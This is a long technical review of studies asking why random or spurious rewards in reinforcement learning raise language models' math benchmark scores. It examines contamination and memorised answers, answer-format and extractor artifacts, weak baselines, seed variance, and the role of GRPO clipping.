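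There is more direct evidence that random rewards can work without leaked problems. *Mirage or Method?* applied the truncation test to Operation, a set of puzzles that define an invented operation and ask the model to apply it. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce the rest of any puzzle, even when given 80% of its text. Yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6%. Rewarding only the answer format raised it to 37.2%, so learning the format may explain part of the gain from random rewards. Correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. Chen and colleagues also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and they say contamination alone cannot explain the gains.

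Random rewards can therefore improve scores without leaked problems, though leaked problems may still account for much of the gain on MATH-500. Qwen's code reasoning may also be partly recall. When it filled in the missing part of a truncated problem, its solution sometimes included Python code. If the pre-training data contained MATH problems with solutions in code, writing code more often could also lead the model to reproduce memorised solutions.

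### Looking for memory inside the network

Qwen may have already memorised the answers, but it failed to give them before training. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by comparing the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on spurious rewards.

The first test used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a piece of text. If a model gives each token in the text a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. As Qwen was trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. Qwen was getting better at going straight from a question to its answer. In Llama and OLMo 2, both perplexities rose.

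One would expect this if training strengthened memorised links between questions and answers. Answer perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench, which also fits this explanation. But the model solves few LiveMathBench problems, so the contrast could also be due to their difficulty.

Yan and colleagues then tried to find where in the network the change takes effect. The model has 28 layers, which process the text one after another. Using a method called path patching, they ran the base model but replaced the output of a chosen part with the output of the same part in the trained model. If the base model then gave the right answer, the replaced output mattered for the improvement.

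Patching the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers regard as a model's main store of facts, restored more correct answers than patching the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Recovery was high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Because it was also high in earlier layers, patching alone doesn't single out a small group of layers. Yan and colleagues combined patching with other measurements and concluded that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer, while later layers adapt to that signal. In one example whose answer was 4, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and layer 23 then strongly promoted the token "4".

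The researchers put the base model's feed-forward weights back into layers 18–20 of the trained model to test the role of those layers. On the MATH-500 problems they classed as leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. Doing the same to layers 21–22 lowered it by only six points. On problems the model had solved both before and after training, accuracy hardly changed. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, showed the same pattern more strongly. Restoring layers 18–20 cut its accuracy from 39.5% to 2.6%, though on only 38 problems.

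The researchers also picked ten neurons in each layer and multiplied their activity by a constant while the model wrote its answer. In layer 18, weakening the chosen neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated sets by up to 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by up to 4.4. The changes had no consistent effect on clean problems. However, the method for choosing neurons favoured those that promote tokens from the correct answer, and strengthening such neurons might raise accuracy whether the model remembers the answer or works it out.

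### How the study identifies leaked problems

Yan and colleagues classed a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, rather than by looking for it in the training data. The main difficulty is that the same change would occur if training had elicited a better method, fixed the answer format or changed the outcome by chance.

The researchers' own results show that the label "leaked" is imprecise. In the experiment that restored old weights, the base model correctly answered 78% of the MATH-500 problems labeled as leaked, even though they had received that label because the base model got them wrong. Its answers to many of them probably varied between attempts. The same rule also labels some LiveMathBench problems as leaked, although the researchers treat that benchmark as free of leaks.

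Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, partly because scores on it changed so much under spurious rewards. But in the truncation test, when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem's text, it reproduced the rest for only 0.4% of the problems. Either the model has stored these problems in some form other than their exact wording, or the layers do something more general than retrieve leaked answers.

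A more selective experiment better shows how much of the gain depends on these neurons. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the supposed memory signal at layer 19 and weakened the neurons only when it appeared. The detector responded to 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems where the model's answer had changed from wrong to right, and to none of the 130 problems in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. Weakening the neurons undid 19 of the 128 improvements. This supports the idea that some gains depend on a pathway the model uses mainly on older problems, but the other 109 answers stayed correct.

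The evidence from Qwen3-8B is mixed. The model completed truncated problems more often than Llama or OLMo 2. It also resembled Qwen2.5-Math-7B in how its later layers changed and in how signal built up across the layers in successful answers. But path patching did not show the distinctive middle-layer pattern, and its results looked more like those for Llama and OLMo 2. Yan and colleagues attribute this to weaker contamination. It could equally mean that the mechanism they describe is less general than the other measurements suggest.

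### Random rewards as a check for leaks

If random rewards bring out memorised answers, developers can use them to check whether a model has already seen the test problems. The developers of Olmo 3 did this after removing known test problems from the data for their reinforcement learning experiments. When they trained the base model with random rewards, its test scores stayed flat or fell, and *Olmo 3* presents this as evidence that the removal had worked.

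This check can miss a leak or suggest one that isn't there. A gain from random rewards does not prove a leak, as the Operation puzzles show. Mao and colleagues also found large gains from random rewards in late mid-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves.

A flat score under random rewards does not prove that the model never saw the test problems. Results can vary greatly between runs that differ only in their random choices. Mao and colleagues saw large gains in four of eight such runs on an OLMo 2 checkpoint, so a developer who had done only one run could easily have missed the effect. A model might also recall leaked answers so reliably before reinforcement learning that random rewards can barely raise its score. Developers could test how sensitive the check is by adding some test problems to the training data of a copy of the model, then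 seeing whether random rewards raise its score on those problems.

For now, if training with random rewards raises a model's score, that is a good reason to search for leaked test problems, but a lack of improvement is only weak evidence that none leaked. Where the training data is open, searching it directly gives better evidence.

### Reworded test problems

Searching training data only for matching text can miss many examples that pose the same task as a test problem in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such examples in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data. A program first ranked examples by similarity of meaning, and a language model then judged whether the closest ones were equivalent to the test problem.

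Researchers found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Olmo 3's filtering method would have removed only 5.8% of the equivalents for CodeForces and 0.1% of those for MBPP.

The search also found that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday conversation, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The developers have since corrected this. Their random-reward check could not have detected the copies, because they ran it on the base model, before the puzzles entered the training data.

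Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of rewording by fine-tuning Olmo 3 Instruct on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They trained the model to imitate worked solutions and did not use reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, for which the model had seen no rewritten versions. Scores on a second test of detective stories stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test, so the lack of change is weak evidence.

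The researchers then mixed four reworded versions of each problem in one half into 10,000 ordinary training examples, matching their estimate of how often such equivalents occur naturally. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the reworded problems. This probably overstates the effect of a typical leak, because duplicating 125 problems at once made MuSR-style stories 5% of the training data, enough for a model to practise that type of problem.

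The gains on the other half can't come from recalling answers, since the models had not trained on versions of those problems. The models seem to have learned something about how MuSR problems work. A truncation test would probably miss this, because it detects remembered wording. Testing on new problems might not reveal it either, since a model that had trained on reworded versions of the old MuSR stories might also do better on new stories in the same style.

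## Answer format, prompts and understated baselines

Even without leaked problems, training can also raise a score by teaching the model to present its answers in a form the marking program can read. The gain then looks larger if the program missed more correct answers before training.

### Correct answers that earn nothing

On most reasoning tests, the model writes freely, and a program called an answer extractor searches the text for the final answer. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a multiple-choice question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ends its solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics gives the same answer but puts B in a box. An extractor that looks only for boxes marks the first answer wrong and the second right.

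A good solution can also fail because it is cut off at the evaluator's length limit, which may happen when a model works slowly or starts repeating itself. In Lyu's tests, almost every output of the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the limit of 2,048 tokens.

Chat templates can also lower a base model's score, because the model may have seen few texts laid out that way. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their template, but they note that base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one.

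RLVR can correct these faults because a similar program assigns its rewards. A rollout with the right answer outside the box earns 0, just like a wrong answer. Training therefore reinforces both boxing the answer and doing the mathematics correctly, and the final score reflects both.

### Scoring the same answers twice

One way to separate them is to score the same answers with a strict extractor and a lenient one. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) did this for four instruction-tuned models, before and after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. The strict extractor accepted only a number after four hash signs. The lenient one looked for the same thing but, if it found none, took the last number in the text.

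| Model and prompt | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +64.3 | +4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4% | 74.5% | +20.1 | +3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +31.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | +13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first of three runs | 65.6% | 85.4% | +19.8 | +4.1 |

By the lenient score, the smallest Qwen model could already do most grade-school arithmetic before reinforcement learning, though the strict score makes it seem to have learned this almost from nothing. Rewording the prompt alone raised its strict starting score by 43 points. The lenient extractor can be wrong, since the last number in a text may not be the model's answer, but human readers who checked the answers in three settings also found smaller gains than the strict score showed. Most of the models still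 improved by four or five points on the lenient score, so format doesn't explain the whole gain.

Lyu applied the same idea to models trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects, where researchers often interpret a gain as transfer. For four pairs of 7B base and trained models, the average gain on three multiple-choice tests was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code. With an extractor that accepted an answer stated either in the box or in the text, the gain on the same outputs was 4.0 points. Across all the comparisons pooled together, format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. When language models read a sample of the responses instead, the figure was 77%.

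The result depends heavily on the extractor. One trained model gained 30.6 points on 500 science questions under two extractors that search only the box. It gained 1.0 point under another that also searches the text for letters, and lost 1.8 points under one that requires a line beginning "Answer:". Lyu generated these outputs with new prompts, so the 82% doesn't estimate how much any published result is inflated.

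Large format gains don't appear in every model or test. In a 32B model trained with DAPO, a different recipe, format accounted for about 2% of the gain, with a wide margin of error. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the 7B base models already boxed nearly all the answers they stated, and the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. Large format gains seem to arise when a test requires an answer format that the model doesn't already use.

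### Starting scores below the official ones

In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu tested this suspicion on seven widely shared papers. They compared each paper's starting score with the model developer's figure or with the standardised scores in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. In most of the papers, the starting score was too low. In several, the trained model's score was lower than the score others had measured for the base model.

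*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven, put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, while the standardised score was 64.3%. The paper on training with a single example, also one of the seven, reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The model's standardised starting score was 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs.

The essay lists several possible causes: unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction, sampling settings other than the recommended ones, and tight length limits. Some of the official figures came from prompts that included worked examples, while the trained models were given none. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

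A more serious objection is that the essay compares published figures and does not retest the trained models. If a better set-up raised scores by 15 points both before and after training, the gain from training would be as large as reported.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three publicly released models trained from it under the same conditions. The base model scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and the trained ones scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%. So the better set-up helped the base model far more than it could have helped the trained ones. Training with informative rewards still raised the score by 12 to 15 points, about half of the 29.1 that Shao and colleagues reported for correct rewards.

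A follow-up post to Spurious Rewards says that the paper's results hold across several prompts. In the paper, runs with three different prompts started from different scores and ended at similar ones. This supports the claim that training works whatever the prompt, but it also means that the size of the gain depends on the prompt.

### Thirty problems and a random seed

Even a well-chosen prompt gives an unreliable baseline on a small test. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The score also depends on the random seed used to sample the model's tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores could vary by as much as 15 points.

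Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of the 30 problems. Its expected score is nine, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 problems, or 8.4 percentage points. Real models vary less, because they nearly always solve some problems and never solve others. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the solutions of a much larger one, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The difference between two runs of this model would have a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, or two problems. Researchers who ran the model once before training and once after could easily report a seven-point gain from chance alone.

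Averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation from 4.8 to about 1.5 points, but it doesn't make up for having only 30 problems, which may happen to suit one model better than another.

Other evaluation choices add to the uncertainty. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved AIME scores by up to eight points.

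A published gain can shrink when other researchers repeat the test. Open-RS3 was trained by reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and its developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. In *A Sober Look*, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7% over ten runs, one point above the starting model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaged 32 runs and got 30.9%. Of the models in *A Sober Look* trained from the same starting point, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with the starting model's 22.3% on AIME 2025.

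Published scores are sometimes lower than those other researchers measure. Tu and colleagues measured 51.6% for a DAPO-trained model whose developers had reported 50.0%, and two other models in their comparison did better than reported on at least one test. They warn that some of these differences come from comparing different measures, such as a score from one attempt per problem and an average over many attempts.

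### What prompts can do for Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Shao and colleagues tested how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 depends on the prompt. They compared Qwen's default instructions with prompts from two other projects, a bare "Math Problem:" label, and a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as placeholder text. The placeholder text produced the highest score. The table also shows the results of the Python opening and of training.

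| Condition | MATH-500 score | Answers the program could parse |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" label | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Opening sentence about Python | 64.4% | not given |
| Placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |
| Default prompt, after random rewards | 70.8% | not given |
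| Default prompt, after correct rewards | 78.5% | not given |

More readable answers explain only a small part of these gains. With the mock-Latin placeholder text, the share of answers that the program could parse rose by 5.2 points, while the score rose by 19.4. With the "Math Problem:" label, that share fell by nearly seven points, yet the score rose by more than six. The prompts must have changed how the model solved problems as well as how it presented the answers. Shao and colleagues did not find out why the placeholder text helped, and other irrelevant texts did not always help.

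Training with random rewards raises the score by 21.4 points over the default prompt, but by only 2.0 points, or ten problems, over the placeholder text. A score near 70% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points from the choice of problems alone, so the 2.0-point gain may be due to chance. Training with correct rewards raises the score by 9.7 points over the placeholder text, or about 48 problems, which is too many to attribute to chance.

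However, the best prompt is not a neutral baseline. Shao and colleagues compared the prompts on the test itself, so the highest score is probably partly due to luck, and no one could have identified the best prompt without knowing the answers. The table gives the trained models' scores with the default prompt only, and another prompt might have raised them too.

A defender of RLVR can also say that searching for a prompt is itself a form of elicitation. If mock Latin raises the score by 19 points, the base model already had the ability and the default prompt failed to bring it out. Training with rewards is then useful because it makes the model reliable under an ordinary prompt and saves the user the search. This is a good defence of RLVR as a tool, but not of the claim that random rewards taught the model mathematics, since mock Latin did nearly as well without changing any parameters.

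The 9.7 points that correct rewards add are harder to interpret, because they could come from elicitation or from learning. Shao and colleagues conjecture that prompts bring out only some of the behaviours that RLVR can, in which case the extra points could still be elicitation. Trying a handful of prompts can't settle the question, because an untried prompt might work better.

### Bringing every model to the same format

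Besides changing the prompt, researchers can give a base model a fairer chance by training it briefly on the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) did this for every model before scoring it. They used reinforcement learning, first on one labelled problem and then on the test questions, with the model's own majority-vote answers in place of the correct ones. In the published figures, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after this training.

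Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. But the practice they give the base model is itself reinforcement learning, and in *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding the majority answer had already given this model nearly the same gain as rewarding the correct one. The base model can catch up using a single correct label and its own votes, which is good evidence that it needed little outside information but doesn't show that it only had to learn the format. The procedure also doesn't erase every difference, because models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 kept their lead.

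In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the trained models with the base model's prompt. The models kept between 41% and 50% of the improvement measured in their own formats. By that estimate, the format accounts for half of the gain or a little more.

The template used during training also matters. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, reported in March that a common set-up for training Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO asks for the result after the word "Answer:", although the base model usually puts it in a box. The mismatch hampered training, and a prompt that matched the model's usual format gave noticeably steadier reasoning. Some of the model's gain in the mismatched set-up may therefore come from overcoming a problem that the researchers introduced. The set-up may also explain why Lyu found almost no format gain for the DAPO model, which rarely boxed its answers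 unless asked.

Training can even make a model less reliable at a format it already used well. When asked to put a number after the hash signs, Qwen2.5-7B did so in 95% of its answers before training. Chang and colleagues then trained it to box its answers, and in four of five runs that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points. A test that accepted only the hash-sign format would have made those models look much worse at mathematics than they were.

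### What a fair baseline requires

Evaluators should test the base model as carefully as the trained one. They should try several prompts on both, including some with worked examples, and choose among them using problems outside the test. Each model also needs sampling settings that suit it and enough tokens to finish its answers. If a paper gives the trained model many attempts per problem, it should give the base model as many. Tu and colleagues ask for a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts, with at least three seeds, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on tests as small as AIME.

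Lyu adds a check that needs no further training, in which researchers name the extractor, report how often it finds an answer in the base model's output, and rescore the stored outputs with a second extractor that accepts other formats. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish the model's answers along with its score, which would let others do the rescoring themselves.

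## How a reward without information can change a model

The gain from random rewards is smaller when measured against a fair baseline, but that doesn't explain why the scores change at all. Random rewards are as likely to penalise a good answer as to favour it, so training on them shouldn't push the model in any particular direction.

A strong model's high accuracy doesn't explain how a reward without information can change it. If most of its answers are right, most of the rewarded ones will be too. But Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so most of the penalised answers will also be right.

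### Why the updates should cancel

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. When a coin toss decides the rewards, every rollout has the same chance of a reward, so the expected advantage of each one is also zero. If the coin is fair, any pattern of rewards is as likely as the same pattern with zeros and ones swapped. Swapping them reverses every advantage and therefore the whole update, so the two updates cancel on average.

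Research on faulty checkers leads to the same prediction. *Checking the Checkers* describes an analysis in which the speed of learning is proportional to J, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, minus the share of right answers it rejects. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss (1 − 0.5 − 0.5), which should produce aimless drift. The survey also reports experiments by Lv and colleagues that fit this prediction. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, but learned nothing when they flipped half.

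However, the argument is only about averages. A single run gets one particular sequence of coin tosses and can wander a long way.

A model's average behaviour can change even when the average update is zero, as Mao and colleagues show with a second-order expansion. Suppose, for example, that a model follows a habit 10% of the time, and a coin toss decides whether the odds of that habit are multiplied or divided by about 2.7. The habit ends up at 23% or 4%, an average of about 14%. A habit at 65%, which is how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes code, would end up at 83% or 41%, an average of 62%. The drift in this simple example makes common habits less common, but a real network is much more complicated, and its optimiser also rescales each update using earlier ones, which can disturb the cancellation further.

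### How clipping could favour old habits

Shao and colleagues suggest that the missing direction comes from clipping, which GRPO uses to limit the size of each change. In their set-up, the algorithm splits each round's 1,024 rollouts into eight portions and updates the model after each one. From the second update on, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts.

For every token, the algorithm computes the ratio r of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. It then tries to maximise

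min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where A is the advantage and "clip" moves r to the nearer end of the range if it lies outside. With the usual limit of ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a positive advantage gets no further push upwards once r passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage gets no further push downwards once r falls below 0.8.

Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average while the ratio of its new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8, so outside that range the remaining pushes move the probability back toward its old value on average.

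Clipping makes this pull favour common tokens over rare ones because its limits are proportional to each token's old probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never limits this token's increase. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024.

The rare token also has a lower limit, at 0.016, below which clipping pushes it back up. The argument therefore holds only if the upper limit matters more often than the lower one. It probably does, because training changes a rare token's probability roughly by multiplication, and multiplying by 1.2 is a smaller change than multiplying by 0.8. Random pushes of equal strength will therefore reach the upper limit first. Rare tokens then lose a little probability on average, common tokens gain some, and the model becomes more likely to do what it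 already tends to do.

By this account, clipping strengthens every model's existing habits but raises scores only when those habits tend to produce correct answers, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing code does. The Llama models had no such habit. Shao and colleagues also measured the average probability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the tokens in its own training answers. This probability rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

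### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways and ran each version with several seeds, which also fix the coin tosses. Two versions keep the clipping code but update the model only once per batch of rollouts, so r is always 1.

| Version | Number of updates | Result with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Normal clipping | Normal | Consistent gains |
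| Clipping deleted from the code | Normal | Very different results between seeds, some of them high |
| One update on all 1,024 rollouts | One eighth | Scores stay within a stable range |
| Batches of 8 problems, one update each | One eighth | Scores stay within a stable range |

None of the versions without clipping improved meaningfully on average, which is the best evidence for the clipping explanation. But the two stable versions are weak evidence because they also had far fewer updates. A random walk with an eighth of the steps typically travels only about a third as far, so these runs might have stayed flat regardless of clipping. Deleting the clipping code is a fairer comparison, and some of those runs still reached high scores, so clipping may make gains more consistent but isn't necessary for them.

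Chen and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with the same model, training problems and main settings. In their runs, the model's MATH-500 score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They used a different prompt, which may matter a great deal because this model's score varies so much with its instructions. If the prompt changes how often the model writes code, the two teams may have been strengthening different habits.

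Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too rare to matter. In their runs on this model, it affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They calculate that, for their settings, the ordinary learning signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The correction's small size alone doesn't rule it out as an explanation, because it may keep pointing the same way while the ordinary signal points in random directions. Suppose each update has a random part of size 17 and a steady part of size 1. After n updates, the random parts add up to about 17 times the square root of n, and the steady parts add up to n. The steady part overtakes the random part after 289 updates, and Shao and colleagues' training makes 2,400 updates in 300 steps. The real correction may be smaller or less steady than this.

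Runs that improve without any clipping are stronger evidence against the explanation. Chen and colleagues report such runs. Mao and colleagues also report 55 runs on OLMo 2 in which no token left the permitted range at any of 27,500 steps, and random rewards still produced gains in some of them. So clipping isn't necessary for a gain, though it might still contribute to the consistent gains that Shao and colleagues saw on Qwen.

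### Other training algorithms

If clipping or some other shortcut in GRPO causes the effect, algorithms without the shortcut should not change the model's score. In the 2025 blog post *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems.

They compared GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, with two algorithms designed to follow the true direction of improvement. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward, and does not clip. REBEL compares pairs of answers and adjusts the model so that the change in their relative probability matches the difference in their rewards.

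RLOO and REBEL improved the model when rewards were correct and left its performance flat when rewards were random. PPO and GRPO could change its performance considerably in either direction with random rewards, and GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another.

GRPO differs from RLOO in clipping and in dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the rewards are coin tosses, the division can't push the model in a consistent direction, because swapping the zeros and ones reverses every advantage but leaves the standard deviation unchanged. It can make the training noisier, though. The standard deviation of a group of zeros and ones is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages, before any rescaling by the optimiser.

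An unbiased algorithm's curve should be flat when averaged over many runs, but the curve for each run should still wander. If individual RLOO runs hardly move, their updates are probably small as well as unbiased. Chen and colleagues note that Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) one fifth of that in *Spurious Rewards*, along with smaller batches, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per rollout. These differences make the two sets of results hard to compare directly, but they don't explain why GRPO moved so much more than RLOO within the same project.

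A rise with one seed and a fall with another looks more like amplified noise than a steady pull towards good habits. Oertell and colleagues found clearer evidence of a pull in a much simpler problem, a two-armed bandit, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options. Both options were equally good on average. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind RLOO, developed no preference, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start. If the options begin at 90% and 10%, for instance, clipping limits the second to 12%, but the first option's limit is 108%, which it can never reach.

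The bandit shows that GRPO can favour the more likely option without any language, memory or reasoning, but we can't infer from it how strong this effect is in a model that chooses among many thousands of tokens at every position.

### Whether greater certainty raises accuracy

Clipping might also work by making the model more certain of its answers. Researchers measure certainty with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers and low when it concentrates that probability on a few. Other groups have reported that training a model directly to lower its entropy can improve its reasoning, even without correct answers to learn from.

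Chen and colleagues found that random rewards lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy when clipping was on and raised it when clipping was off. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so greater certainty can't be the general explanation for the gains.

Their theory helps explain why entropy changes even when the expected update is zero. Like the drift in habits, this is a second-order effect, and its direction depends on the model's starting probabilities. Without clipping, in a choice between two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option starts with a probability below about 82%, and rises if it starts above that.

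Becoming more certain helps a model only if it becomes certain of correct answers. When Chen and colleagues replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME exams, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated over 20 passes through the data without meaningful improvement. They also give an example in which a model trained on harder problems settled on a worse set of answers as its entropy fell. Two stronger models did improve early in training on the AIME problems. They were QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from Alibaba, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

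Without clipping, random rewards raised the distilled Llama model's MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates grew out of control and the score collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping keeps training stable and adds no useful signal of its own.

Clay and colleagues link entropy to the range of training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. According to Mao and colleagues, the model improved with the mathematics problems, but with the WildChat prompts it barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. Clay and colleagues argue that narrow training can strengthen good answers the model already tends to give, while broad training spreads its probability more evenly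 and damages its abilities.

Clay and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They say that common answers collect more chance rewards because the model samples them more often, but frequent sampling also gives those answers more chance penalties. One set of prompts was also 100 times as large as the other, so breadth may not be the only cause. Still, the contrast suggests that the prompts help determine which abilities change, even when the rewards carry no information.

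### Why stronger models might benefit more

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how many of a model's rollouts are correct. They noticed that stronger models gained more from random rewards and had smoother training curves. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

To measure the damage, they take a group of G rollouts, n of them correct. With correct marking, each correct rollout gets a reward of 1 and the group average is n/G. The correct rollouts together then lie above the average by n × (1 − n/G), or n(G − n)/G. This is the total push towards correct answers, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The damage is the part of this push that is lost when a coin assigns the rewards. Its expected value is

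E = n(G − n)/G

With 16 rollouts, the expected damage is 8 × 8/16 = 4 when eight are correct and 14 × 2/16 = 1.75 when 14 are correct. Chen and colleagues see the smaller damage as a reason stronger models are more likely to improve.

But the expected damage is exactly as large as the push under correct marking. The stronger model loses less because it had less to lose. Subtracting one from the other leaves nothing in either case:

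| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Push with correct marking | Expected damage from the coin | Expected push left | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

Suppose the coin rewards five of the eight correct rollouts and three of the eight wrong ones. The correct rollouts then get a push of +1 instead of +4. The coin is equally likely to reward three correct rollouts and five wrong ones, which gives the correct rollouts a push of −1.

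Chen and colleagues also show that as a model gets stronger, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups in which rewarded wrong answers outnumber unrewarded right ones. This finding describes how the damage arises, but the expected push is still zero.

The formula helps explain why stronger models train more smoothly, since the random push varies less with 14 correct rollouts than with eight. But it varies just as little with two, so the formula also predicts that very weak models train smoothly.

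Smaller variation could contribute to a rise indirectly. If a run drifts into a state where most answers are right, the random pushes weaken and the run may stay there. Shao and colleagues describe similar runs, which drift for a while, reach a high score and then hold it. This explanation is only a conjecture, and by the same logic a run could get stuck at a low score.

Mao and colleagues tested whether rollout quality alone explains which models improve. They trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, on the same stored sets of rollouts with the same coin-toss rewards. They ran each combination of checkpoint and rollout set 16 times.

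| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint in training | Score before | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts, so something in the model besides the quality of its answers must affect the result. Mao and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' analysis, which concerns models learning from their own fresh rollouts. But it does show that the number of correct rollouts can't be the whole explanation. The best result, 80.0%, even came from rollouts by a checkpoint that solved only 2.5% of the problems.

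### Differences between seeds

That best run also makes its group's average misleading. It gained 66.5 of the about 72 points that the group's 16 runs gained in total, while the other 15 together gained about five or six.

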